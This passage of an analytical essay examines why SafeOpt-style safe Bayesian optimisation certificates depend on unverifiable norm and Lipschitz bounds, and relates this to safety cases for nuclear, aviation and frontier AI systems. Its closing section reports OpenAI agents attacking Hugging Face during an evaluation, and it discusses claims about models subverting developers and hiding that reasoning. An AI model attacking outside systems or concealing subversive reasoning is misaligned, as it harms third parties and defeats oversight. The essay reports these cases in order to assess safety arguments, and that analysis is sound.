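Here σ(x) is the standard deviation at the time of certification, which is the right value if the algorithm uses only its current interval. The original SafeOpt intersects its confidence intervals across steps, so the lower bound that certifies a setting may come from an earlier step, when σ was larger. The formula then needs that larger value. The original SafeOpt also uses L to extend the safe set from settings already certified. When it certifies a new setting this way, σ is the standard deviation at the already certified setting, and if both constants are too low, the two shortfalls add up.

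In the earlier example of a single noise-free flight, the neighbouring setting passed the threshold of 0 with B = 5. If the true norm is 10, its score could be as low as −1.20. Similarly, if the code fixes the multiplier β at 2 but the valid value is 14.6, a certified setting can fall below the threshold by up to 12.6 standard deviations.

How serious it is to set the constant too low depends on what happens when the system crosses the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues mention robots that a crash doesn't damage, so that it only spoils a trial. A few crashes may then be acceptable in exchange for faster learning, and a slightly low constant is a mild error. They contrast this with cases where a violation destroys the robot or harms a patient, and SafeOpt was designed for cases like these.

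Some systems also change abruptly at the edge of safety. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state shrinks towards zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. Starting from 1, the state reaches about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps in the first case and 22,000 in the second. If the score depends on how far the state ends up from zero, the Lipschitz constant between these two settings is more than 100 million. The bound (L′ − L) · d still holds, but with a constant this large it doesn't rule out a catastrophe. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth in their unsafe regions, so an assumed constant may be roughly right among safe settings and far too low just beyond them.

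An engineer could set h above the truly dangerous level by a buffer b. Shortfalls of up to b would then be harmless, so the buffer would be enough for any true constant up to L + b/d. But to choose b, the engineer needs an upper limit on the true constant, which is the number that was missing in the first place.

### The certificate still reads 99 per cent

None of these failures changes the probability stated in the certificate, because the user fixes δ before the search. The scores do not affect the widths of SafeOpt's intervals either, because neither the computed multiplier nor the standard deviation depends on them. If SafeOpt tried the same settings on two machines with true norms of 2.5 and 10, it would compute equally wide intervals for both and state the same probability of 99 per cent. In the experiment with B = 2.5, the 1,338 runs with violations had the same certificate as the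 8,662 without.

SafeOpt does not correct itself after a violation. In the version that Fiedler and colleagues describe, no setting ever leaves the safe set, so an unsafe setting stays certified even after a measurement below the threshold. SafeOpt also keeps the same B and every other certification that relied on it.

The operator would notice a crash but could miss a smaller violation, because noise can lift an unsafe score above the threshold h. Noise can also push a safe score below h, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that such false alarms may trigger costly emergency stops. To avoid them in LoSBO, they suggest setting E to twice the actual noise limit. If the premises hold, every newly certified setting then has a true score at least one noise limit above h. A reading below h at such a setting would therefore prove that a premise was false, but only after the machine had tried the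 setting.

### LoSBO with the wrong model

LoSBO's safety rule does not use B or the kernel. To measure the benefit, Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with SafeOpt when the Gaussian process was wrong. Both algorithms received a correct Lipschitz constant and took 20 measurements per run. SafeOpt computed its multiplier from the function's norm under the function's own kernel, which was 10.

In one test, the researchers made the model's length-scale four times too long, so that it expected a much smoother function than the real one. They report safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent, for the worst function. These two figures cannot both be right, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the one per cent the certificate allowed. The error could not make LoSBO unsafe, and LoSBO's performance appeared to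 suffer less than SafeOpt's.

Choosing too long a length-scale can also make B wrong, because a function's norm depends on the kernel. With the Matérn kernel used for the drone and a single input, quadrupling the length-scale can increase the norm by a factor of up to eight. B = 10 could then be a correct bound with the shorter length-scale while the function's norm with the longer one is as high as 80.

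When the researchers made the length-scale five times too short, both algorithms found worse settings. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length-scale made almost no difference.

LoSBO also did better when the model was correct, reaching a final performance of 90.90 per cent against 82.45 per cent for SafeOpt with the true norm. Almost every run started. LoSBO used β = 2 throughout, which is too low for valid intervals, but its safety does not depend on β.

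These results show the benefit of removing B from the safety rule, provided that L is correct. The experiments never gave LoSBO an L that was too low, but the shortfall formula shows that LoSBO could then violate the safety limit too. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues find L easier to interpret, but accept that a very cautious value would also inhibit LoSBO's exploration. Their grid search for L included unsafe inputs, which an operator could not safely try on a real machine.

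## Why data can refute the assumption but not confirm it

Two measurements can prove that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too low. If the noise never exceeds E, readings of y at x and y′ at x′ show that

L ≥ (|y − y′| − 2E) / d(x, x′).

Suppose two drone flights at gains 0.02 apart score 2 and 1, and E is 0.1. The true L is then at least 40 points per unit of gain, so an operator who assumed an L of 10 was wrong. But measurements cannot prove that an assumed L is high enough. Even a million readings with gentle slopes between them give only a minimum for L, which more readings can raise but not lower. The function may still be steeper between two settings that nobody has compared.

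The same is true of the RKHS norm, for which finite data in general give only an underestimate (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*). Without noise, the Gaussian process's estimate m is the function of smallest norm that passes through all the measured points. The true function passes through them too, so its norm is at least ‖m‖, and any assumed B below ‖m‖ is wrong. Each new measurement adds a point that m must pass through, so ‖m‖ can rise but never fall. With noise, a curve through the readings may be more jagged than the true function, so instead of ‖m‖ the operator has to use the smallest norm of any function that passes within E of every reading.

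### An unsafe function that fits every measurement

For any set of noise-free measurements and any untested setting x*, one can write down a function that matches all the data and is unsafe at x*. The construction starts with a function v that is zero at every measured setting x₁, …, xₙ:

v(x) = k(x, x*) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ are the ones that make v vanish at each xᵢ. At x* itself, v equals σ(x*)², the square of the model's standard deviation there. Now subtract a multiple of v from the fitted function m:

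g(x) = m(x) − a · v(x) / σ(x*)².

At the measured settings, g equals m, so g fits the data exactly. At x*, g is lower than m by a, which can be any number.

The norm of g follows from a basic property of an RKHS, which is that the inner product of any function in the space with k(·, x) equals the function's value at x. Since m is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the measured settings, and v is zero at all of them, the inner product of m and v is zero. The same property gives ‖v‖² = σ(x*)². The squared norms therefore add up:

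‖g‖² = ‖m‖² + a² / σ(x*)².

An error bound that Wenzel and colleagues use implies that any function that fits the data and falls by a at x* has at least this norm.

In the earlier example, one flight scored 2, and SafeOpt certified the setting 0.01 away if B = 5 but not if B = 10. Suppose the drone makes a second flight 0.01 beyond that setting and scores 2 again. With the drone's kernel, the model now estimates 2.06 at the setting between the two flights, with a standard deviation of 0.134, and ‖m‖ is 2.08. If B = 10 and the threshold is 0, the lower bound there is 2.06 − 10 × 0.134 = 0.72, so SafeOpt certifies the middle setting.

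Now let a = 3.06. The function is then 2 at both flown settings and −1 between them. Its squared norm is about 4.3 + 520.5, so its norm is about 22.9. If this were the true function, both flights would have gone exactly the same way. B = 10 excludes it, but B = 25 allows it. The two flights refute every B below 2.08 and are consistent with every larger value. SafeOpt certifies the middle setting when B is at most about 15.4, but not when B is higher.

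The Lipschitz constant L has the same problem in this example. The two flights have equal scores, so the slope between them is zero and they give no useful minimum for L. Yet if the score fell to −1 midway between them, L would have to be at least 300.

A third flight, at the middle setting, would show whether that setting is safe, but only by taking the risk that the certificate was supposed to prevent. If it also scored 2, the same construction would produce an unsafe function in either of the two smaller gaps. To fall to −1 halfway across one of them, the function needs a norm of about 64. Denser measurements thus force an unsafe function to be more irregular, but only an assumed limit on irregularity can rule it out. Measuring every setting on a finite grid would eliminate the gaps, but the drone would have to fly all 10,000 settings, including those that make it crash.

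### Confidence bands and unknown smoothness

Statisticians have studied the same problem for functions observed with noise. A confidence band is a pair of curves, computed from the data, that should enclose the unknown function with a stated probability. A band is called honest if it does this for every function in an agreed class, and adaptive if it becomes narrower when the function is smoother, without anyone specifying the smoothness. SafeOpt needs honest bands, and an operator who cannot supply B would also like them to be adaptive.

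In general, no confidence band is both honest and adaptive. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) summarises an early version of this result, which Low proved in 1997. Low showed that honest intervals for a probability density at a single point cannot have a smaller expected width than fixed-length intervals sized for the least regular functions under consideration. Estimates can adapt, so a statistician can estimate a function well without knowing how smooth it is, but cannot say how accurate the estimate is.

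Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, gives the cost in terms of a smoothness order γ. Roughly, γ is the number of derivatives for which a bound holds, and γ = 1 is the Lipschitz condition. If the statistician knows γ, the width of the best honest band shrinks in proportion to

(n / ln n)^(−γ/(2γ+1)),

where n is the number of measurements. When n / ln n grows a thousandfold, a band for γ = 2 becomes about 16 times narrower. If the band also has to cover functions with γ = 1, it becomes only 10 times narrower, even when the true function has γ = 2.

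*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) treats a case close to SafeOpt's, a lower bound on a function's value at one point when its Lipschitz constant is at most C. It applies the interval designed for the worst function in this class to a completely flat function. With large samples, this interval is 95.2 per cent as efficient there as one that still covers the whole class but does as well as possible on flat functions. So even in this favourable case, a method that estimates C from the data must either gain almost nothing or fail to cover some functions in the class. In a simulation study, popular methods that tune themselves to the data covered the truth at rates substantially below their stated confidence level.

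This argument requires a class of functions that contains the average of any two members and the negative of each member. The functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B form such a class, so the argument applies to a norm bound. However, the theory assumes that the measurement points are chosen in advance, whereas SafeOpt uses earlier measurements to choose each new setting.

*Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) concludes that a researcher has to choose the smoothness constant beforehand. It recommends using knowledge of the problem where possible and repeating the analysis for a range of plausible constants. An economist can publish the results for several constants and let readers judge, but a drone operator who repeats the analysis still has to decide whether to fly the drone with the next setting.

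Armstrong and Kolesár list several ways to avoid specifying C, all of which change the problem. One is to require correct coverage only on average, which is too weak for SafeOpt's proof. Another is to assume something about the function's shape, for example that the score only rises as a gain increases, which helps if an engineer has good reason to believe it.

A third option is to assume that the function is self-similar, meaning that its smoothness norm is similar at large and small scales. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) shows that this assumption is both necessary and sufficient for adaptive bands. Data can then be used to estimate the function's smoothness, because its coarse features indicate how rough its fine features are. The assumption excludes functions like g in the drone example, which look smooth at the scale of the measurements but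 have a narrow dip between them.

Bull argues that self-similar functions are typical of their class. Giné and Nickl, who proposed the condition, showed that the functions it excludes form a small set in a topological sense. These are reasonable grounds for treating self-similarity as a mild assumption in mathematics, but weaker grounds for assuming it of a machine, which may respond smoothly over a wide range of settings and then abruptly become unstable.

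Self-similarity also has a constant, which Armstrong calls ε. It sets how much roughness must be visible at every scale, relative to the most that the smoothness class allows. Armstrong proves that an adaptive band has to be wider by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2γ+1)). For Lipschitz functions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes this factor ten times larger. The band has to be this wide even if the true function is far more self-similar than the chosen ε requires. The data cannot determine ε either, so anyone who assumes self-similarity to avoid guessing L has to guess ε instead.

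### Estimating the norm with random functions

Since 2024, Abdullah Tokmak and various co-authors have proposed four methods that do not rely on an assumed norm. Three of them compare the unknown function with computer-generated random functions.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates functions that pass through the measurements, allowing for noise, and vary randomly elsewhere, then calculates the norm of each. Its algorithm looks for a B that is at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. In three toy examples with a true norm of 1, this minimum was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

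In place of the norm bound, the paper assumes that the true norm is no greater than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. That average depends on the limit the user sets on the size of the random coefficients. The paper acknowledges that one can design functions that violate this assumption. The construction above produces one for any set of noise-free data, because ‖g‖ exceeds any average when a is large enough. In effect, the user still chooses a bound on the norm, though one that tightens as measurements come in. An engineer seems no more likely to know the right limit on the random coefficients than the right B.

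One experiment deliberately set PACSBO's limit too low for a function with a norm of 2. PACSBO stayed safe, whereas SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not. But PACSBO also uses a neural network to predict the norm, and the researchers explain that with such a low limit the algorithm may just return the network's prediction. The result is encouraging evidence about the network, for which the researchers have no proof.

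Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 paper replaced the premise about an average with one about probability. It assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the real norm is unlikely to be among the very largest. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next one as B. This B is high enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent. That bound holds with 99 per cent confidence, to allow for an unrepresentative set of random functions. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of a safe search is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent.

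The researchers tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it fell below the true norm for two of them, well within the 10 per cent allowed. But they had built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, from kernels with random centres and coefficients. The test supports the calculation when the premise is roughly true, but it is not evidence that the premise is true of a drone.

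A drone's score function is a single fixed function, not a draw from a known distribution. Tokmak and colleagues accept this and write that their premise in effect imposes a prior on f. They reply that assuming a tight B also imposes prior knowledge, which is correct, but the guarantees differ. The 99 per cent applies to the drone in question if B is valid, whereas the 89 per cent is an average, under the prior, over all the functions the drone might have had, possibly including some for which the search usually fails. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann returned to assuming a known norm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, which suggests that the estimators have not yet replaced that assumption.

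*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops the norm. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm generates random functions, called scenarios, that fit the measurements. At each setting, the highest and lowest values among the scenarios serve as the bounds on the true score. In one example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 scenarios to enclose the unknown function with 90 per cent probability. A refined method, which counts how many scenarios determine the bounds, needed 674 in its final round.

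This approach assumes that, given the data, the unknown function and the scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption is easier to examine than B because an engineer can look at plots of the scenarios and consider whether the machine could plausibly behave that way. The scenarios can also contain sudden jumps, which a finite Lipschitz constant would rule out.

But the premise is also stronger. SafeOpt needs a limit on how irregular the function is, whereas this method needs the right probability for every kind of function, including those with rare, narrow dips. The procedure for fitting scenarios to the data also generally gives a different distribution from the one given by Bayes' rule, so even a user who starts with exactly the right distribution may have a false premise after the first measurement. The researchers call their choice a modelling assumption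 on which the guarantees depend, and leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's because it covers each trial separately. The paper's settings allow each trial up to a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, so 20 trials could include two violations on average. The team ran 20 trials on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, and saw no violations. That is a good result for the method, but 20 trials are too few to show much about rare failures.

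### Extrapolating from denser grids

Wenzel and colleagues measure the function on increasingly fine grids, compute ‖m‖ for each grid, and extrapolate the rising values to their limit on an infinitely fine grid. This method uses no random functions. Their theory covers kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family. For these kernels, they prove that the norm of the remaining error f − m shrinks at least as fast as a certain power of the grid spacing if and only if f is smoother than membership in the RKHS requires. One of their algorithms uses this pattern to estimate the norm of f, and another uses it to estimate an upper bound on that norm.

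Their main premise is that f has some extra smoothness, which the user does not have to quantify. Of the four replacements for B, this is the easiest to believe, because it is qualitative and many functions in engineering probably satisfy it. But it does not limit the norm on its own. f can have a narrow, perfectly smooth dip between two points of the finest grid and still satisfy the premise, with every measurement unchanged. The extrapolation works only if the pattern on the finite grids already matches the pattern in the limit, which the same measurements cannot establish. The researchers call their algorithms "to some extent heuristic" for this reason, and compare them to using the normal distribution for a finite sample.

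In their experiments, the estimates were very accurate. They tried nine functions, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and knew the true norm for the one-dimensional functions. They state that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but for sin(2πx) with the roughest of three kernels, the supposed upper bound is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. An error this small would hardly matter in practice, but it shows that the algorithm's output is an estimate, while SafeOpt's proof requires a bound.

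The method is best suited to functions that a computer can evaluate anywhere without risk. Wenzel and colleagues apply it to a chemical reactor's controller, which has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Solving it may take too long in real time, so an engineer would like to replace the controller with a fast approximation whose error has a known limit. They estimated the norm to be 45.96, and the resulting error limit for an approximation based on 50 points held at every point they checked on a 100 by 100 grid.

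### Collecting the data safely

On a physical machine, the operator has to collect the data for a norm estimate safely, just as for an estimate of L, and this safety requirement rules out a dense grid of drone flights. The operator could run Wenzel and colleagues' method on a simulator, but it would return the norm of the simulated score function, and the operator would still have to assume that the real function is no rougher.

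PACSBO and the 2025 algorithm start from a few safe settings and update the estimate as the safe set grows. They therefore certify the first new settings using an estimate made from very little data, which depends mostly on how the user generates the random functions. Later measurements help, but they all come from settings that the algorithm has already certified.

In the 2025 paper, Tokmak and colleagues estimate separate norms for small cubes around the settings already tried, because a function's roughness in distant, unsafe regions need not limit the search. This lets the algorithm explore faster. But the search needs a valid bound for the untried settings in each cube, some of which may be unsafe.

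In the earlier example, a system multiplies its state by a number a at every step. Between a = 0.9998 and a = 0.9999, which are both safe, the slope of the score is about 0.45 per unit of a. An operator who multiplied this slope by 1,000 as a precaution would assume a Lipschitz constant of about 450, far below the at least 100 million needed to cover the unsafe setting at a = 1.0001.

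## How much a conditional certificate adds to a safety argument

An operator who cannot verify B still has to decide whether to fly the drone. The certificate guarantees at least a 99 per cent chance of a safe search if its premises are true, so the operator must also allow for the chance that they are false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) made this argument about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk in *Probing the Improbable*. A reported risk of one in a billion is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound, but arguments that look sound turn out to be flawed far more often than once in a billion.

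### Adding the doubt about the premises

Let A stand for "all the premises are true", and let harm mean that the search tries an unsafe setting. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A) ≤ δ + P(not A).

The certificate caps P(harm | A) at δ, but puts no limit on P(harm | not A).

Suppose δ is 0.01 and the operator is 90 per cent confident in the premises. On the worst of Fiedler and colleagues' test functions, 13.4 per cent of searches tried an unsafe setting when B was too low. If we use that rate for P(harm | not A), the total risk is at most 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.134 × 0.1, or about 2.2 per cent. Cutting δ a hundredfold lowers this bound only to about 1.3 per cent. Raising the operator's confidence from 90 to 97 per cent, with δ still at 0.01, would lower it almost as much, to about 1.4 per cent.

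The 13.4 per cent is a shaky input, because it comes from one function and one size of error in B. The total changes a great deal with other values:

| P(harm \| not A) | Total risk, δ = 0.01 | Total risk, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.859% (average of the 100 test functions) | 0.99% | 0.09% |
| 13.4% (worst test function) | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

A smaller δ is worth having if a false premise rarely leads to harm. Reducing δ hinders the search only slightly, because δ affects the confidence multiplier far less than B does. A designer can therefore offer a certificate with an impressively small δ while leaving most of the risk unchanged.

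In the first row, accounting for doubt about the premises gives a total slightly below δ when δ is 0.01, but more than nine times δ when δ is 0.0001. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can move an estimate either way, but argue that when the claimed probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

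They also split A into three claims: that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate and that the calculations are correct. For SafeOpt, the theory includes the belief that each pair of gains has one fixed score. The model includes B, the kernel and the noise limit, and the calculations include the proof and the code. A computer that checks every line of the proof reduces only the doubt about the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

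The two probabilities in the sum describe different kinds of uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. δ describes the first, since it limits how often noise would spoil the search if the drone repeated it many times. P(A) describes the second. It is a degree of belief, because B = 10 either is a valid bound for this drone or isn't.

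Littlewood and Rushby faced the same difficulty with the probability that a program contains no faults. They suggest treating the program as a random draw from all the programs its development process might have produced. For B, the equivalent would be all the machines whose bounds engineers would choose by the same method. The share of those machines with a valid bound would be a frequency, but estimating it would require a record of many machines and their true norms. Without that record, the 2.2 per cent is based on one operator's beliefs. A colleague who is only 60 per cent confident in the premises would calculate 6 per cent from the same certificate.

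The difference also matters to a company that uses the same B for a whole fleet, because noise disrupts each drone's search independently, while an invalid B can affect all the drones at once.

### What the certificate contributes

Without a certificate, the operator has to argue directly that every setting the search will try is safe. Thirty clean flights are weak support for that. Even if future settings were random draws from the same population as past ones, 30 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That bound doesn't apply to a search that moves into new territory, because its future settings don't come from the same population.

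LoSBO's certificate replaces that broad claim with a claim about L and the noise. In the earlier example with L = 10, a single flight certifies every setting within a distance of 0.2. Flying those settings might help the search find better gains, but if the premises hold, it adds nothing to the argument that they are safe, so the operator can work on checking L instead. A reviewer who distrusts the result has to name which premise they doubt, which gives them and the operator something specific to investigate.

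The statement ‖f‖ ≤ B is narrower than the claim that the search stays safe, but it can still be stronger. It is a single inequality that restricts the scores at all 10,000 settings together, including those the search never reaches. It can also be false while the search stays safe, as happened in most runs with B = 2.5.

### When the premise has better support than the conclusion

A certificate helps if its premises were more credible than the conclusion was before anyone saw the proof, or if they are easier to check. The words "before anyone saw the proof" are necessary. Anyone who accepts the derivation has to accept that

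P(safe) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(A).

With δ = 0.01, nobody can consistently be 90 per cent sure of the premises and only 50 per cent sure that the search is safe. The proof shows that one of these figures has to change, but it doesn't determine which. An engineer with independent grounds for the 90 per cent should become at least 89 per cent confident in safety, while one with good reasons for the 50 per cent should lower their confidence in the premises to 51 per cent or less. If long experience has already made someone 95 per cent confident in safety, a certificate whose premises seem 60 per cent likely doesn't help, because it only sets a lower bound of 59 per cent.

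The certificate for the pendulum can pass this test. No finite number of trials could show that the pendulum will never fall, whatever state in a region it starts from. But if a real pendulum's mechanics are well understood, an engineer could calculate L_f from the equations of motion and measurable limits on mass, length and friction. The engineer would still have to trust those equations, but much more evidence supports them than supports the claim that this controller never fails.

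The norm bound, B, is a weak basis for a safety argument. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety relies on a numerical bound on the norm. An operator's confidence in B may come mainly from similar searches that went well. But those searches are already direct evidence that the method tends to be safe, so using them to justify B and then applying the theorem adds no new evidence. Critics of guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for proving AI systems safe, make the related objection that the proof only moves the problem elsewhere.

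Operators can always make B more credible by raising it, but this shrinks the safe set. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) calls the general trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. For the norm, the law follows from probability theory. Every function with a norm of at most 5 also has a norm of at most 10, so nobody can consistently be more confident in a bound of 5 than in a bound of 10.

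Manski lists choosing assumptions to produce a predetermined conclusion among his bad practices, and calls it conflating science and advocacy. An operator who lowers B until a stalled search resumes is doing this, perhaps without noticing.

### Reporting how the result depends on the constant

The simplest report gives only an overall probability, such as the 2.2 per cent. A manager can compare it with a limit on acceptable risk, but it merges δ, the operator's confidence and a guess about P(harm | not A) into one figure.

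Manski deals with a similar sum in surveys where some people don't answer. The overall result includes those people, but the data contain nothing about what they would have said. He recommends leaving the unknown term free and reporting the resulting range, rather than assuming that the two groups are alike. For the drone, with 90 per cent confidence in the premises, that range is 0 to 10.9 per cent. The statistician Cochran helped to propose a similarly cautious analysis of surveys in 1954, but later judged its results too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the credible assumptions support, and that researchers should acknowledge this. His approach suits the drone, since any narrower range would depend on a rate that nobody has measured.

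A second kind of report shows the safe set as a function of the assumed constant. Take the earlier example of a single noise-free flight that scores 2, with a threshold of 0:

| Assumed B | Distance certified around the flown setting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.0061 |
| 20 | 0.0030 |
| 50 | 0.0012 |

Each doubling of B from 5 onwards roughly halves the distance, so with two gains it cuts the certified area to about a quarter. Readers who disagree about B can each use the row for the value they believe. With noisy measurements, the operator can report the whole table under a single δ. The noise term in Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier doesn't contain B, so the same noise event, with probability at most δ, applies to every row.

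The operator can also report the constant at which the conclusion breaks. Without noise, SafeOpt without L certifies a setting as long as B is no higher than

B* = (μ(x) − h) / σ(x).

For the setting 0.01 away from the single flight, B* is about 6.2. The second flight, on the far side of that setting, raises it to about 15.4. This increase measures how much the second flight added, even if people disagree about B. Someone who believes the norm is at most 10 should reject the setting after one flight and accept it after two, while someone who can't rule out a norm of 25 should reject it both times.

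For LoSBO, the breaking constant is

L* = (y − E − h) / d(x, x′).

With a noise-free score of 5 and a threshold of 3, L* is 13.3 for a setting 0.15 away. An engineer can consider whether the drone's score could fall by more than 13.3 points per unit of gain. A norm of 15.4 is much harder to relate to a drone, and it changes with the kernel. The breaking constant is therefore most useful when the premise has a physical meaning and engineers write down what they believe about the constant before they see the result.

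The operator can't decide whether to fly from the table and the breaking constant alone. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst-case shortfall from the best possible decision is smallest. If a setting might be safe or unsafe, flying could cause a crash, while staying on the ground could mean missing an improvement in the controller. Under minimax regret, the operator stays on the ground if the crash would be the greater loss. This rule needs no probability for B, so it gives the same answer whether a crash is likely or barely conceivable, and an operator who has some evidence about B would be ignoring it.

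### Components that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show how an uncertain proof can add a lot to a safety argument when there is also a second safeguard. Their work grew out of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs on about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

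Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels to estimate how often both fail is a mistake, because a situation that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the main channel's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, assuming that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so if both probabilities are known, a main channel failure on one demand provides no information about whether the backup is perfect.

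Assessors don't know these probabilities exactly, and they may have doubts that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term, C, and bound the probability of failure by

C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B,

where P_A is the assessors' probability that the main channel fails and P_B is their probability that the backup is imperfect. With C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the result is about 0.00002. The shared doubt contributes half of it. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 0.0001 or 0.00001, however good the evidence, and Littlewood and Rushby read these limits as a judgement that such doubts never fully disappear.

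A channel with a valid proof of correctness may still be imperfect, because the proof is relative to a specification that may be wrong. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge had produced correct commands for the pumps but couldn't put them on the data bus. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed. The fault lay in the rule for judging whether a control computer was healthy.

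Suppose the drone has a second safeguard, a pilot who can rescue it in 99 of every 100 searches that include an unsafe setting. The chance of a crash is then at most 0.109 × 0.01, or about 0.11 per cent, even if an invalid B always leads to an unsafe setting. Cutting δ could never reduce the risk this far, because the pilot reduces the risk from false premises and cutting δ doesn't. But the pilot has to be just as reliable when B is badly wrong, and the drone might then become unstable too quickly for anyone to react.

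### Assumptions and doubts in safety cases

Engineers in many safety-critical industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to Littlewood and Rushby, engineers list the losses to avoid and how often they could tolerate each one, then collect evidence and use it to argue that the system stays within those limits. A well-supported claim about one part of the system can serve as evidence in the case for the whole.

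A conditional certificate supports one claim in such a case, and each of its premises becomes another claim that needs its own evidence. For the drone, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| A score of at least h means no crash | Test flights | An unstable controller may score well in a short flight |
| The search tries only settings that score at least h | SafeOpt's theorem, if the claims below are true | δ |
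| The norm is at most B | The engineer's judgement | No known way to derive B from engineering knowledge |
| The starting settings are safe | Repeated flights | Measurement error |
| The noise stays within its limit | Repeated flights | Noise may be larger at untried settings |
| The software follows the theorem | Code review | Shortcuts such as a fixed multiplier |

The theorem supports only the second row, and the third has the weakest support. The first row isn't a premise of the theorem, so an operator who wants the probability of a crash has to include it in A.

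*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed applying the idea to the most capable AI models and argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

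OpenAI's guidelines also include procedures for finding false assumptions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes a dissent report in which a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run. SafeOpt, by contrast, never withdraws a certification. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but considers them far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implements them.

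One such assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and describes several layers of protection that reduce dependence on any one safeguard.

Extra layers help, but their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict the product rule to special cases in which one channel is so simple that it might be perfect. The sandboxes and monitors around a frontier model are much more complex than a hard-wired reactor shutdown. If two such layers each missed one attack in 1,000, together they could miss far more than one in a million.

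In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial tests do not elicit subversion.
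- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could hide the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence. Treating the four claims as independent would therefore overstate the support for the case.

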